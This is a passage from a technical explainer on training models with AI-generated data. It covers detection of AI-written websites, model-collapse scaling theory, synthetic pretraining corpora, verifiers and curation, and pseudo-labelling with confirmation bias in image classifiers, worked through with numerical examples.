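Judging a whole site is more accurate than judging a single page, because a detector's mistakes on separate pages partly cancel out. In He and Govindan's tests, their method missed 15% of AI-written sites when it checked one page per site, but only 1.5% when it checked 15 pages. It also wrongly flagged fewer human-written sites. The method only works on sites with enough prose, and the cheap detectors it uses fail on text from the newest models. He and Govindan say that a commercial detector would catch sites with such text, but at more than 300 times the cost.

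A filter is also more likely to wrongly flag some kinds of human writing than others. One of the human-written sites that He and Govindan's method flagged hosts the Bible. Language models have seen that text so often in training that they predict it easily, and Binoculars flags text that is easy to predict. Filtering a whole corpus this way could remove much of the most widely copied human text.

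A watermark makes detection easier by changing how the model writes. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half at each step, and the program slightly favours one half. Human text uses the favoured half about 50% of the time. If watermarked text uses it 65% of the time, a passage of 200 tokens will typically contain 130 favoured tokens. If each token in human text is treated as a coin toss, about one passage in 75,000 of that length would contain at least 130. Anyone with the key can run the check, but paraphrasing replaces tokens and weakens the signal.

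To create a provenance record, the publisher attaches a signed statement of who made a file, when and with what tools. The signature shows whether anyone has altered the file since, but the record is lost when someone copies the text into a new page. Watermarks and provenance records both depend on developers and publishers taking part, so a page with neither could have come from a person or from any model whose developer didn't add them.

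## Language models pretrained on text written by other models

Some developers deliberately generate text with AI models and use it for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's model Trinity Large, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion of them came from rephrasing web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) mentions two trillion rephrased tokens in an earlier dataset, Nemotron-CC, and presents synthetic data as a response to the shortage of usable real text.

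Two papers by a group mostly at Meta and New York University contain some of the strongest warnings against this practice. Both concern scaling laws, which describe how fast a model's error falls as its training data grow. If the error is proportional to *T*^(−1/3), where *T* is the number of training examples, halving it takes eight times as much data. In the scaling-law sense, a model collapses when adding data no longer reduces its error, even if the model is still good.

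### How a missing tail flattens a scaling law

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) begins with a learner that can only memorise. Each question has one right answer, which the learner gives only if that question appeared in training. The questions follow Zipf's law, so the *i*th most common one occurs with frequency proportional to 1/*i*^β. With β = 3/2, the learner's error falls as *T*^(−1/3), where *T* is the number of training examples.

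Now suppose that the training examples come from a generator that only ever produces the *k* most common questions. The error becomes roughly proportional to

*T*^(−(1 − 1/β)) + *k*^(−(β − 1)).

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. With β = 3/2 and *k* = 1,000, the missing questions make up 2.4% of those people ask, so the error can't fall below 2.4%. The curve flattens at around *k*^β examples, about 32,000 here.

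Some of the cutting is deliberate, much like truncation in image generators. Top-*p* sampling, for example, draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold a set share of the probability, such as 90%. But a generator has a cut-off even without such a setting, because its training set was finite. In this example, a generator trained on a million real questions learns roughly the 10,000 most common ones.

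Lowering the temperature makes the tail thinner without removing it, so the error keeps falling with more data, but more slowly. In the same model, halving the error takes about ten times as much data at a temperature of 0.9, and about a thousand times as much at 0.3, which one series of TinyStories runs used. If each generation is trained on the previous one's output, the second term of the formula grows in proportion to the number of generations.

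A little real data eventually removes the error floor. If 2% of the examples are real, the error stays flat until the dataset reaches roughly 1.6 million examples and then falls again. After that, the error is about what the real examples would give on their own, so the synthetic 98% no longer helps. Synthetic data help most when the learner has few real examples and the generator has seen many more.

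Dohmatob and colleagues also consider buying real examples of rare questions only. They find that these examples have to start almost exactly where the generator's knowledge ends, and they call examples from further out "worthless". That is fair for the scaling law, because any gap leaves a floor. But with *k* = 1,000, buying enough real examples of everything beyond rank 2,000 would lower the floor from 2.4% to 0.7%, an improvement many developers would pay for.

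Unlike a pure memoriser, a neural network can often answer a new question by drawing on similar ones, so Dohmatob and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on about 2.2 million 128-token passages from WikiText-103. The model generated the last 32 tokens of each passage from the first 96, using a temperature of 0.9 and top-*p* sampling, and its successor learned from this output. The first model's text was still useful for training up to a point, but the second model's text was much less useful. Mixing in a random 2% of the original passages greatly reduced the damage.

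In another experiment, a small network learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When it trained only on another network's answers, it failed to learn some divisors that a network trained on correct answers had learned.

### One synthetic example in a thousand

The memorising learner could recover because the generator's answers were incomplete but never wrong. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies synthetic answers that are wrong, and finds that real data don't restore the scaling law as long as synthetic data make up a constant share of the training set.

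Their simplest case is a linear regression with *d* inputs. In the real data, the coefficients are *w* and the noise has variance σ². In the synthetic data, the coefficients are *w* + δ, where δ is a fixed error. The learner fits one line to everything, because it doesn't know which examples are synthetic. If their share is *p*, then with more and more data the fit approaches the weighted average of the two sets of coefficients:

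(1 − *p*)*w* + *p*(*w* + δ) = *w* + *p*δ.

Let *c*² be the average squared gap between the synthetic and the real predictions. With *n* examples, where *n* is much larger than *d*, the expected error is about

σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*².

Only the first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The table shows this for 100 inputs with σ² and *c*² both equal to 1, so that the synthetic predictions are typically off by as much as the noise.

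| Synthetic share | Error that remains with unlimited data | Examples needed before the first term is that small |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 100 million |

One synthetic example in a thousand can stop further data from helping, but only after 100 million examples, when the remaining error is a millionth of the noise. The 2024 preprint gives 1% as its example of a harmful share. The 1-in-1,000 figure comes from the abstract Dohmatob and colleagues published at ICLR in 2025. People sometimes credit it to the *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues, which is about a different experiment.

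The result depends on δ staying the same size however much data the developers collect. In the loops studied by Turgeman and Tirer, a constant share of real data led to the truth because each new generator made smaller mistakes, on average, than the last. Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data as any training data whose distribution deviates from the real one, so a careless human annotator who makes the same mistake throughout would cause the same floor. The theorem is about a constant amount of consistent error, and whether AI text contains such error is an empirical question.

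Dohmatob and colleagues' own test on language models gives only a partial answer. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on mixtures of simple children's stories and a similar model's imitations of them. A moderate share of imitations slowed the improvement from additional data. The expected plateau did not appear within the experiment, though they think it eventually would.

They also compared models of three sizes trained only on imitations. The larger models did better with fewer than 10 billion tokens of training but worse with more than 30 billion. A large model can reproduce its training data more closely, including the mistakes, so more capacity does not always help.

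### Rephrased pages and invented textbooks

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models to find out what happens at a larger scale. The models had 100 million to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The real text came from Common Crawl, without quality filtering. The synthetic text came from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a large amount of human text.

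Mistral produced two kinds of rephrased text. For the first, it rewrote a web page in clear prose like Wikipedia's, and for the second, it turned the page into questions and answers. It also wrote "textbooks" from scratch, with only keywords or outlines from web pages to suggest the subject. Kang and colleagues then measured the loss on Wikipedia text and 14 other kinds of English writing. For models with 1 billion parameters, they found the following:

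| Synthetic text | All synthetic | Two thirds synthetic | One third synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased web pages | No better than web text | Better than web text | Better than web text |
| Textbooks | Clearly worse than web text | Worse than web text | Better than web text after about 20 billion tokens |

At the larger data budgets, a model trained on one third rephrased text needed 5 to 10 times less training to reach the same loss as one trained on web text. A finer search over mixtures found that the best share of Wikipedia-style rephrasing was about 30% at every scale tested. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

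These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that any synthetic data must make a model worse. When Kang and colleagues fitted curves to their results and extrapolated to unlimited data and model size, every mixture of web and synthetic text had a lower estimated minimum loss than web text alone. But this is a long extrapolation from models with 3 billion parameters, and they caution that their findings need checking on models with more than 100 billion.

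The regression from *Strong Model Collapse* suggests one reason why a mixture can work better than either source alone. Its real training data match the test perfectly, but unfiltered web pages don't match a test made of Wikipedia articles and other selected writing, so the web data have a consistent error of their own. If the two sources' errors are unrelated, averaging them partly cancels both, and the best mixture contains some of each source. A 30% synthetic share would be best if the synthetic source's squared error were a little over twice the web's. Rephrased pages surely share some errors with their originals, so the analogy is only rough.

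The gain might also be smaller in practice, because the baseline was an unfiltered crawl, which few developers would train on. A good filter may provide some of the same benefit as rephrasing with less computation. The saving of 5 to 10 times leaves out the computation used to rewrite the pages with Mistral. The gain was measured by average loss, although Kang and colleagues did find that synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of tokens than web text.

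### A model trained on nothing but synthetic text

*It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, describes a recipe that goes further and uses no web text. Its corpus, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion synthetic tokens built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a small number of other documents.

One model reads a Wikipedia passage and writes questions about it. A second model receives a question, the passage and a similar passage from elsewhere, and writes an answer along with its reasoning. The team found that asking one large model for questions produced a narrow range of phrasings even when the instructions varied, so they trained a dedicated question-writing model and drew six features at random for each question, including difficulty, language and style. In 20% of cases the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that a model trained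 on the corpus does not learn that every question has a confident answer.

Very little of SYNTH is independent of human writing. Its questions were written by a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which was trained for the task on the output of an unnamed frontier model. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters helped with the arithmetic. All of these models had been trained on huge collections of text before SYNTH existed. Even the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens.

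The team trained several models on SYNTH from scratch. To isolate the effect of the data, they also trained two copies of their 600-million-parameter model on real text with the same amount of computation. One copy made about 17 passes over 9 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, and the other made slightly more than one pass over 130 billion tokens of educational PDF documents. Neither could answer multiple-choice questions in a valid format, so the team trained both further on conversations and practice questions.

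The SYNTH model scored 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests and 24.3% on eight tests with open-ended answers. It beat the other two models by 16 to 17 points on the multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on the open-ended ones. But SYNTH contains multiple-choice questions, so its model was trained on that format throughout, while the other two were trained on only about 100 million tokens of it. They also had no frontier model to learn from. The comparison is good evidence for structured lessons from a strong teacher model, but weaker evidence about synthetic text in general.

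In another test, models were asked about 500 of the Wikipedia subjects in SYNTH, and a language model checked each claim in their answers against the article. Precision in the table is the share of claims the article supports, out of those it supports or contradicts. The last column also counts claims the article doesn't settle.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Precision | Supported share of all claims |
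|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, dense | 0.6 billion | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | About 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | About 5 trillion | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| SYNTH, mixture of experts | 13 billion, 1 billion active | 50 billion | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| OLMoE | 7 billion, 1 billion active | About 5.1 trillion | 82.6% | 33.4% |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, the "active" ones, for each token.)

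On 600 Wikipedia subjects outside the corpus, the larger SYNTH model declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects in the corpus, and its precision fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE, which learned from the web, declined only 7% of the time and had a precision of 81%. The rare facts in SYNTH are largely those in its chosen articles, and repeating each passage in many forms doesn't add others. To teach the model about telecommunications, the team had to add new source documents. Its accuracy on one telecommunications test then rose from 41.6% to 56.7%.

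### What the generator brings in

In the *Nature* experiment, each model learned from text written by an equally small predecessor. The pretraining runs differ from this in ways that affect how errors spread.

A rephrased page still carries information from a real document. If a page describes a rare breed of rabbit, the rewritten version probably does too, even if the generator would never have mentioned the breed unprompted. The range of subjects comes from the source collection, and the generator mainly affects wording and detail, though it can still drop or invent facts. When Mistral generated textbooks, its sources supplied little more than a topic, so more of the content came from the model's own distribution. Training on the textbooks alone gave clearly worse results.

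A stronger teacher adds information that its student lacks. In the memorising model from *A Tale of Tails*, a student trained on 10,000 real examples could answer roughly the 500 most common questions, while a teacher trained on a million could answer about 10,000. The student can therefore learn a great deal from the teacher's output before the questions the teacher can't answer limit further improvement.

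Larger teachers don't always produce better training text, though. Kang and colleagues had three sizes of Llama 3 rephrase the same pages. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was more useful than text from the 3-billion model, but text from the 70-billion model was no better than the 8-billion model's, and it was worse for Wikipedia-style rewriting. The researchers suggest that how varied a model's output is and how closely it follows instructions may matter more than its size.

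These results cover only one round of generation and training. Kang and colleagues did not test a generator that had itself learned from rephrased text, written by a generator trained the same way. In such a chain, each page might still start from a real document, but the generators' shared patterns of wording could build up.

### What a verifier adds

Suppose a generator gets 60% of answers right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 540 right ones and 80 wrong ones. The accepted answers are 87% right, although neither the generator nor the verifier is especially reliable.

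This improvement came from the verifier, which multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The generator produced both right and wrong answers and did not distinguish between them. Each of the verifier's verdicts carries about 0.39 bits of information about whether the answer is right, compared with 0.97 for a perfect verdict. If the verifier accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the odds would stay the same and the developer would just have less data.

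Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work out how good a verifier has to be. They study a simple classifier that has to assign points to one of two groups, using labels from an imperfect generator. If the verifier accepts a fraction φ of the right labels and ψ of the wrong ones, the classifier succeeds as long as the generator's error rate is below

1/(1 + ψ/φ).

For the verifier in the example, that limit is 82%. With unlimited data, the classifier learns the best possible rule below the limit, where most of the accepted labels are right, and the exact opposite rule above it, where most are wrong. With limited data, the switch is not so sudden. The theorem assumes that the verifier's decisions on different examples are independent, given whether each label is right or wrong.

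Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a network that calculates eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. After training on 200,000 correct examples, its answers were within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate only 19.2% of the time. Its probability ratings therefore did not help to pick out the accurate candidates.

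Next, they trained new networks on its answers. Without a verifier, the new networks were worse than the generator, even when trained on 10 million examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new networks began to beat the generator when the verifier kept every good answer and rejected about half of the bad ones.

This verifier had access to the correct eigenvalues, which are easy to compute. Similar checks are available for much code and mathematics, but not for most writing. In a second experiment, a Llama 2 model was trained on about 38,000 human-written news summaries, then used to summarise all 307,000 articles in the collection. A model trained on only the generated summaries that shared the most words with the human ones performed better than a model trained on all the human summaries. But this selection used the human summaries that synthetic data are meant to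 replace.

When a fine-tuned Llama 3 model selected the summaries instead, the result was about as good as random selection, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2. Selection by the Llama 2 generator worked better. Feng and colleagues think this was partly because it could choose among many articles outside its original training set, which still supplied real information. A model that judges its own answers to a fixed set of questions lacks this source of information.

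### How little outside help is enough

Rejecting bad answers does not help with a question that the model never gets right. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) adds an outside source of answers, such as a human annotator. In every round, the model tries each question many times, and if a quality check finds a correct answer, that answer goes into the training data. The outside source answers the remaining questions, and its answers also enter the data, even though most of them may be wrong.

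Suppose the outside source correctly answers 10% of the questions it receives. The next model, trained on those answers, will sometimes repeat a correct one, and with enough attempts the quality check will find it. The set of unsolved questions shrinks by about a tenth each round, so fewer than 1% remain after 50 rounds. Amin and colleagues prove that this process can bring the model as close to perfect accuracy as desired. With 10,000 questions and one choice of settings, their theorem guarantees at least 99% accuracy, with high probability, after 74 rounds of 179 attempts per question.

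They describe the requirements as "nearly minimal", but this is true only of the outside answers. The quality check has to be perfect and easy to run, since it judges every attempt. The learner has to reproduce the proportions in its training data exactly. The outside source has to answer at least 10% of the remaining questions correctly, however hard they are, so an annotator who knows only the easiest tenth of a subject would help in the first round but not afterwards. Within these limits, the theorem supports spending scarce human effort on the questions that the model keeps getting wrong, a rule that Amin and colleagues also tested with success.

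### The selector's taste

A verifier can fail to detect the same mistakes that a generator makes. Suppose the wrong answers accepted by the verifier in the earlier example all contain one mistake that it never detects. After the first round, 87% of the data are right and 13% contain the mistake. If the next model reproduces those proportions, the verifier accepts all of its wrong answers but still rejects 10% of its right ones. The share of right answers in the data falls to 86%, then to 70% after ten such rounds and 45% after twenty. Because the first round of checking brought a large improvement, a developer who stopped measuring there would expect further rounds to improve the data too.

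Often there is no right answer, and people keep the outputs they like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) shows that repeated retraining on selected outputs moves the model towards what the selectors prefer. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) likewise describes such selection as implicit preference training that can improve the model by the selectors' standards, under suitable assumptions about how they choose.

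A small example shows how fast this can happen. A generator makes pictures of ten kinds of object in equal numbers, so 10% show airplanes. Users look at two pictures at a time and publish one, and the next generator learns only from published pictures. If users always choose an airplane when there is one, the share of airplanes rises to 19%, 34%, 57%, 81% and 97% in five rounds. A slight preference has the same effect more slowly. If users choose the airplane only 60% of the time when just one of the two pictures shows one, the share reaches 43% after ten rounds and 85% after twenty.

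Including real data limits the shift but doesn't remove it. If half of each training set consists of real pictures, 10% of which show airplanes, the share of airplanes in the generator's output settles at 32% under the strong preference.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports the same kind of drift in an experiment with CIFAR-10 images. The selection rule favoured the airplane category, and the retrained generator produced more and more airplanes. Adding real photographs brought the mix of categories closer to the original. But when some selectors were attackers who chose pictures to mislead the model, a limited amount of real data did not undo their influence.

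## Image classifiers that learn from their own guesses

Developers train image classifiers on pseudo-labels, which are labels guessed by a model, because true labels are expensive. A hospital might have 100,000 X-rays but a radiologist's labels for only 500. In self-training, the developers train a classifier on those 500, use it to guess labels for the rest, and then train it on both the radiologist's labels and the guesses.

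### From early self-training to pseudo-labels

The idea is much older than deep learning. *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) credits it to papers by Scudder in 1965 and McLachlan in 1975. *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014) recounts that Yarowsky used it in 1995 to identify the meaning of an ambiguous word in a sentence, starting from a small set of labelled sentences.

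The survey *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic procedure. The classifier labels the examples it is most confident about, these join the training set, and a new classifier trains on the enlarged set. The cycle repeats until nothing is left to label. Each round takes only some of the examples, because a classifier retrained on its own guesses for every example would just reproduce them.

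*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) brought the method to deep neural networks in a simple form. At every update, the network labels an unlabelled image with the class it predicts as most probable. These pseudo-labels have zero weight for the first 100 passes over the data, and their weight then rises steadily until pass 600. Lee warns that too much weight disturbs training even on the labelled images. On handwritten digits, pseudo-labels cut the error from 21.9% to 16.2% with 100 labelled images, and from 3.7% to 2.8% with 3,000.

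Lee also explains that training on pseudo-labels amounts to pushing the network towards certainty about the unlabelled images. This helps if its guesses are mostly right, but if they are wrong, it becomes more certain of its mistakes.

### How a wrong guess outweighs a true label

The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is −log of the probability it gives to the label. The network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to a class's score is

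predicted probability − target,

where the target is 1 for the class that the label names and 0 for every other class. Training moves the score in the opposite direction to the slope, so a negative value raises the score and a positive value lowers it.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat". If the photograph has no label, its pseudo-label is "dog". The slope for "dog" is then 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so training raises the dog score. If a person has labelled the photograph "cat", the slope is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, so training lowers the dog score, and the true label has a larger effect than the pseudo-label would.

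But the two kinds of label rarely come in equal numbers. Networks train on small batches of images and add up the pulls from each batch. Take a batch of 100 similar cats, of which one has a true label and 99 have the pseudo-label "dog". The pseudo-labels pull the dog score up with a total force of 99 × 0.4 = 39.6, and the true label pulls it down with 0.6. If the network responds to all 100 images in the same way, training continues like this:

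| Probability of "dog" | Pull up from 99 pseudo-labels | Pull down from one true label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 39.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.90 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The pulls balance when the predicted probability of "dog" is 0.99, which is the share of labels that are "dog". The network goes from an uncertain prediction to near certainty in the wrong answer, even for the image with the true label. The procedure gives that label the same weight as each of the others, but it counts the network's own guess as evidence 99 times.

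To correct the mistake, training would have to bring the probability below 0.5. The pseudo-labels would then change to "cat", and every label would pull the model toward the right answer. In this example, getting below 0.5 requires a batch in which more than half of the labels are true. Amin and colleagues found the same threshold for their learner that looks for a cut-off on a line.

A real network is more flexible and may memorise the labelled cat as an exception. That image's influence on training then falls to zero, and the other 99 images keep their wrong labels.

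A soft pseudo-label keeps the whole prediction, here 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", instead of rounding it to a single class. Its pull starts at 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so at first it doesn't oppose the true label. The pull grows as the prediction moves away from the stored one, and the two labels' pulls balance when 99 × (0.6 − *p*) = *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of "dog". This gives *p* = 0.594. If the network then stores 0.594 as the new soft label and trains again, the probability falls by another 1%. After 19 rounds it is below 0.5 and the answer changes to "cat", which would never happen with rounded labels.

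### What Arazo and colleagues measured

Confirmation bias occurs when a network overfits to its own wrong pseudo-labels. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with "two moons", a set of 1,000 points that form two interlocking crescents. Four points in each crescent were labelled. Plain pseudo-labelling separated the points with a straight line that cut through both crescents. Adding two remedies made the boundary follow the gap between the crescents much better.

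One remedy was mixup, which blends two training images and their labels. A blend of 70% of one image and 30% of another gets a target of 0.7 for the first image's class and 0.3 for the second's. If the first image's pseudo-label is wrong, training pushes the network towards a probability of only 0.7 for the wrong class, so it is less likely to become certain. The other remedy was to include a minimum number of labelled images in every batch of 100.

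They measured the effect on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The table gives the error on 5,000 validation images:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| With a quota of 16 | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

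All four rows use soft labels. Arazo and colleagues write that these did better than rounded ones, but they publish no error rates for that comparison.

With 500 labels, plain pseudo-labelling may have done worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. A network trained only on the labelled images had an error of 43.6%, though it was tested on different images and had extra safeguards against overfitting. With 4,000 labels, pseudo-labelling did clearly better in the same comparison, with an error of 11.4% against 19.3%.

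The quota matters most when labels are scarce, since 500 labels among 50,000 images average only one per batch of 100. Sixteen true labels can't outweigh 84 identical mistakes, but they can change which label is more common when the guesses are almost evenly split. Suppose that a tenth of all images show cats, and that the classifier has guessed "dog" for 55% of the unlabelled ones. Without a quota, an average batch contains 5.4 cats labelled "dog" and 4.6 labelled "cat". With a quota of 16, it contains 4.6 labelled "dog" and 5.4 labelled "cat". A quota can also be too high. At 64, the error with 500 labels rose to 19.4%.

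Arazo and colleagues also tracked the network's confidence in its wrong predictions. This confidence rose sharply during plain training, and mixup and the quota both reduced it.

Their loss had two further terms. One pushed each prediction towards a single class, and the other kept the network from putting every image in the same class, which would be a version of the constant-output solution. When they made the first term five times stronger and the second eight times weaker, the error with 500 labels was 84%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing.

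For the final tests, they added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and random changes of colour. They also tested on SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class selection from ImageNet. The table compares this version with a network trained on the labelled images alone, also with mixup:

| Dataset | Labelled images | Error, labelled images only | Error, with pseudo-labels |
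|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 / 1,000 / 4,000 | 37.6 / 28.6 / 15.9% | 8.8 / 6.9 / 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 / 10,000 | 52.7 / 39.4% | 37.6 / 32.2% |
| SVHN | 250 / 500 / 1,000 | 53.2 / 20.7 / 11.7% | 3.7 / 3.6 / 3.6% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 4,000 / 10,000 | 72.0 / 60.0% | 56.5 / 46.1% |

These are large gains, but someone with only 500 labels in total should expect smaller ones, because Arazo and colleagues chose their settings using 5,000 labelled validation images and report each run's best epoch. The results also depend on the network's design. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, one design had an error rate of 9.4% and two others had about 24%.

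### Confidence thresholds

Another remedy is to train only on guesses that the network is confident about. FixMatch, a widely used method, accepts a pseudo-label if its probability exceeds 0.95. In the cat example, this threshold would discard all 99 guesses of 0.6, so none would counteract the true label. According to *MTSSL* (2026), such a threshold is still the main way to reduce confirmation bias.

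A confidence threshold rejects wrong pseudo-labels only when the network is unsure of them. Once training has pushed the confidence in a wrong answer to 0.99, that answer will pass. Even when most of the accepted pseudo-labels are correct, the wrong ones can outnumber the true labels. If a network with 500 labelled images accepts 20,000 pseudo-labels and 97% of them are right, 600 are wrong.

Confidence is an especially poor guide when some of the unlabelled images belong to none of the classifier's classes. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to label a ferret as one or the other, and may do so with high confidence. *C-Score* (2026) points out that selecting images by confidence assumes a confident prediction is also a valid one, which may not hold for web-style collections, where nobody has checked that the unlabelled images belong to the task.

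A high threshold can also leave the network with too little data. Zhu, Ke and Lau (2023), in *Towards Self-Adaptive Pseudo-Label Filtering for Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that a threshold of 0.95 rejects almost every pseudo-label early in training, so the network learns mostly from the few labelled images and overfits them. In a run on CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels, the loss on test images rose between roughly the 20th and 40th of 300 passes, while the loss on the labelled images kept falling. By the time more pseudo-labels passed the threshold, the labelled images had largely determined the boundary between the classes.

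*Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) notes that the images that pass the confidence threshold are mostly easy ones that add little new information. Training on them changes the network little, because a pseudo-label with a predicted probability of 0.96 produces a gradient of only 0.04 in magnitude on that class's logit. FixMatch gets more out of such images by predicting the label from a lightly altered version and training on a heavily altered one, for which the network is less confident.

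Zhu and colleagues derive the threshold from the data. After each pass, their method fits two overlapping curves to the network's confidence scores, treats the higher-confidence curve as the correct guesses, and weights each pseudo-label by its estimated chance of belonging to that curve. This reduced FixMatch's error on CIFAR-10 from 13.8% to 7.5% with 40 labels, but by only 0.1 percentage points with 4,000. The method still assumes that correct guesses are more confident than wrong ones, so it can't identify a group of very confident mistakes.

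The methods FlexMatch and FreeMatch also adjust their thresholds during training, and FlexMatch does so separately for each class. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) presents a method for using the examples that thresholds reject. Adding a learned label correction to an adaptive threshold did not help by itself and sometimes made the results worse. The correction worked best when the method also selected examples by how useful they were for training.

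### Averaged teachers and second opinions

Pseudo-labels can draw on earlier versions of the network as well as the latest one. *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* averages the predictions that a network made for each image in different training passes, because the average is likely to be more accurate than the most recent prediction. A later method, Mean Teacher, averages the network's parameters over the course of training instead. The averaged network, called the teacher, produces the targets for the network being trained, called the student.

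Suppose the teacher's prediction moves 1% of the way towards the student's after every update. Both give "dog" a probability of 0.4 for a photograph of a cat, and then a bad batch pushes the student to 0.9. If the student recovers within ten updates, the teacher reaches only 0.45 and its label stays "cat". If the student's error persists, the teacher crosses 0.5 after 23 updates and its label changes to "dog", which reinforces the error. Averaging therefore filters out short-lived errors but only delays lasting ones. In the comparison that Arazo and colleagues compiled for CIFAR-10 with 500 labels, Mean Teacher had an error of 27.5%, compared with 43.6% for training on the labelled images alone and 8.8% for their own method.

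A teacher can also stay fixed. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used majority votes as pseudo-labels for language models and found training more stable when the votes came from a fixed earlier model.

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. In co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998, two classifiers use different information about the same example, and each learns from the other's labels. *Combating Confirmation Bias* (Ding, Yin and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to matching entries in a Chinese and an English database of facts. The method started with 4,500 known pairs and added matches that a model rated close enough. Both correct and wrong matches accumulated over the rounds.

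Two changes reduced the errors. The first allowed each entry only one counterpart, which removed all multiple matches. The second trained several models in parallel and kept only the matches that all of them found, which greatly reduced the remaining errors. The one-counterpart rule is an outside signal because it comes from knowledge of how the databases work. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence because they all learned from the same known pairs and can share a mistake.

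### When self-training helps

Unlabelled photographs are real data, and they show which images resemble each other. If the images in each class form a separate cluster, a few labels are enough to match the clusters to classes, and the unlabelled images show where the boundaries are. In the two-moons example, the gap between the crescents is visible without labels. If the true classes were instead the left and right halves of the picture, self-training would wrongly move the boundary towards that gap. Amini and colleagues report that unlabelled data help only when their layout is related to the labels, and that in some studies they made no difference.

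A theorem makes the condition precise. Two images count as neighbours if small alterations, such as a shift or a change of colour, can make them look the same. A class expands by a factor *c* if any small group of its images, together with their neighbours, is at least *c* times as large as the group itself. A new network then learns to fit the pseudo-labels while giving the same answer to an image and its altered versions. The pseudo-label denoising theorem, on which *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) draws, says in its standard form that the new network's error is at most

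2/(*c* − 1) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × μ,

where μ is the share of images for which an alteration can change the answer. If *c* = 5, μ = 1% and 20% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the new network is wrong at most 12.5% of the time.

The network improves because a small group of mislabelled cat images resembles a larger number of correctly labelled ones. A network that treats similar images alike can't fit both sets of labels, and it fits more labels by classifying the mislabelled images correctly.

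The first factor is below 1 only if *c* is greater than 3. A group that already covers more than a third of its class cannot triple in size, so the pseudo-labels must be right for more than two thirds of every class. *COSMOS* (2026) relies on the same conditions for a system in which many users' models share only pseudo-labels. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) proves a similar result for cases where errors on some classes matter more than on others.

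Part of the outside signal in this theorem is the developers' knowledge that a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after the image is shifted. The theorem is of little use for a dataset if nobody knows which alterations leave the correct label unchanged. The expansion factor is also hard to check for real photographs.

Experiments also show the need for a good start. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, ran FlexMatch on the two moons with 2, 5, 10 and 20 labels per class. The pseudo-labels ended up about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. FlexMatch corrected few of its wrong labels after the first 25 of 200 training steps.

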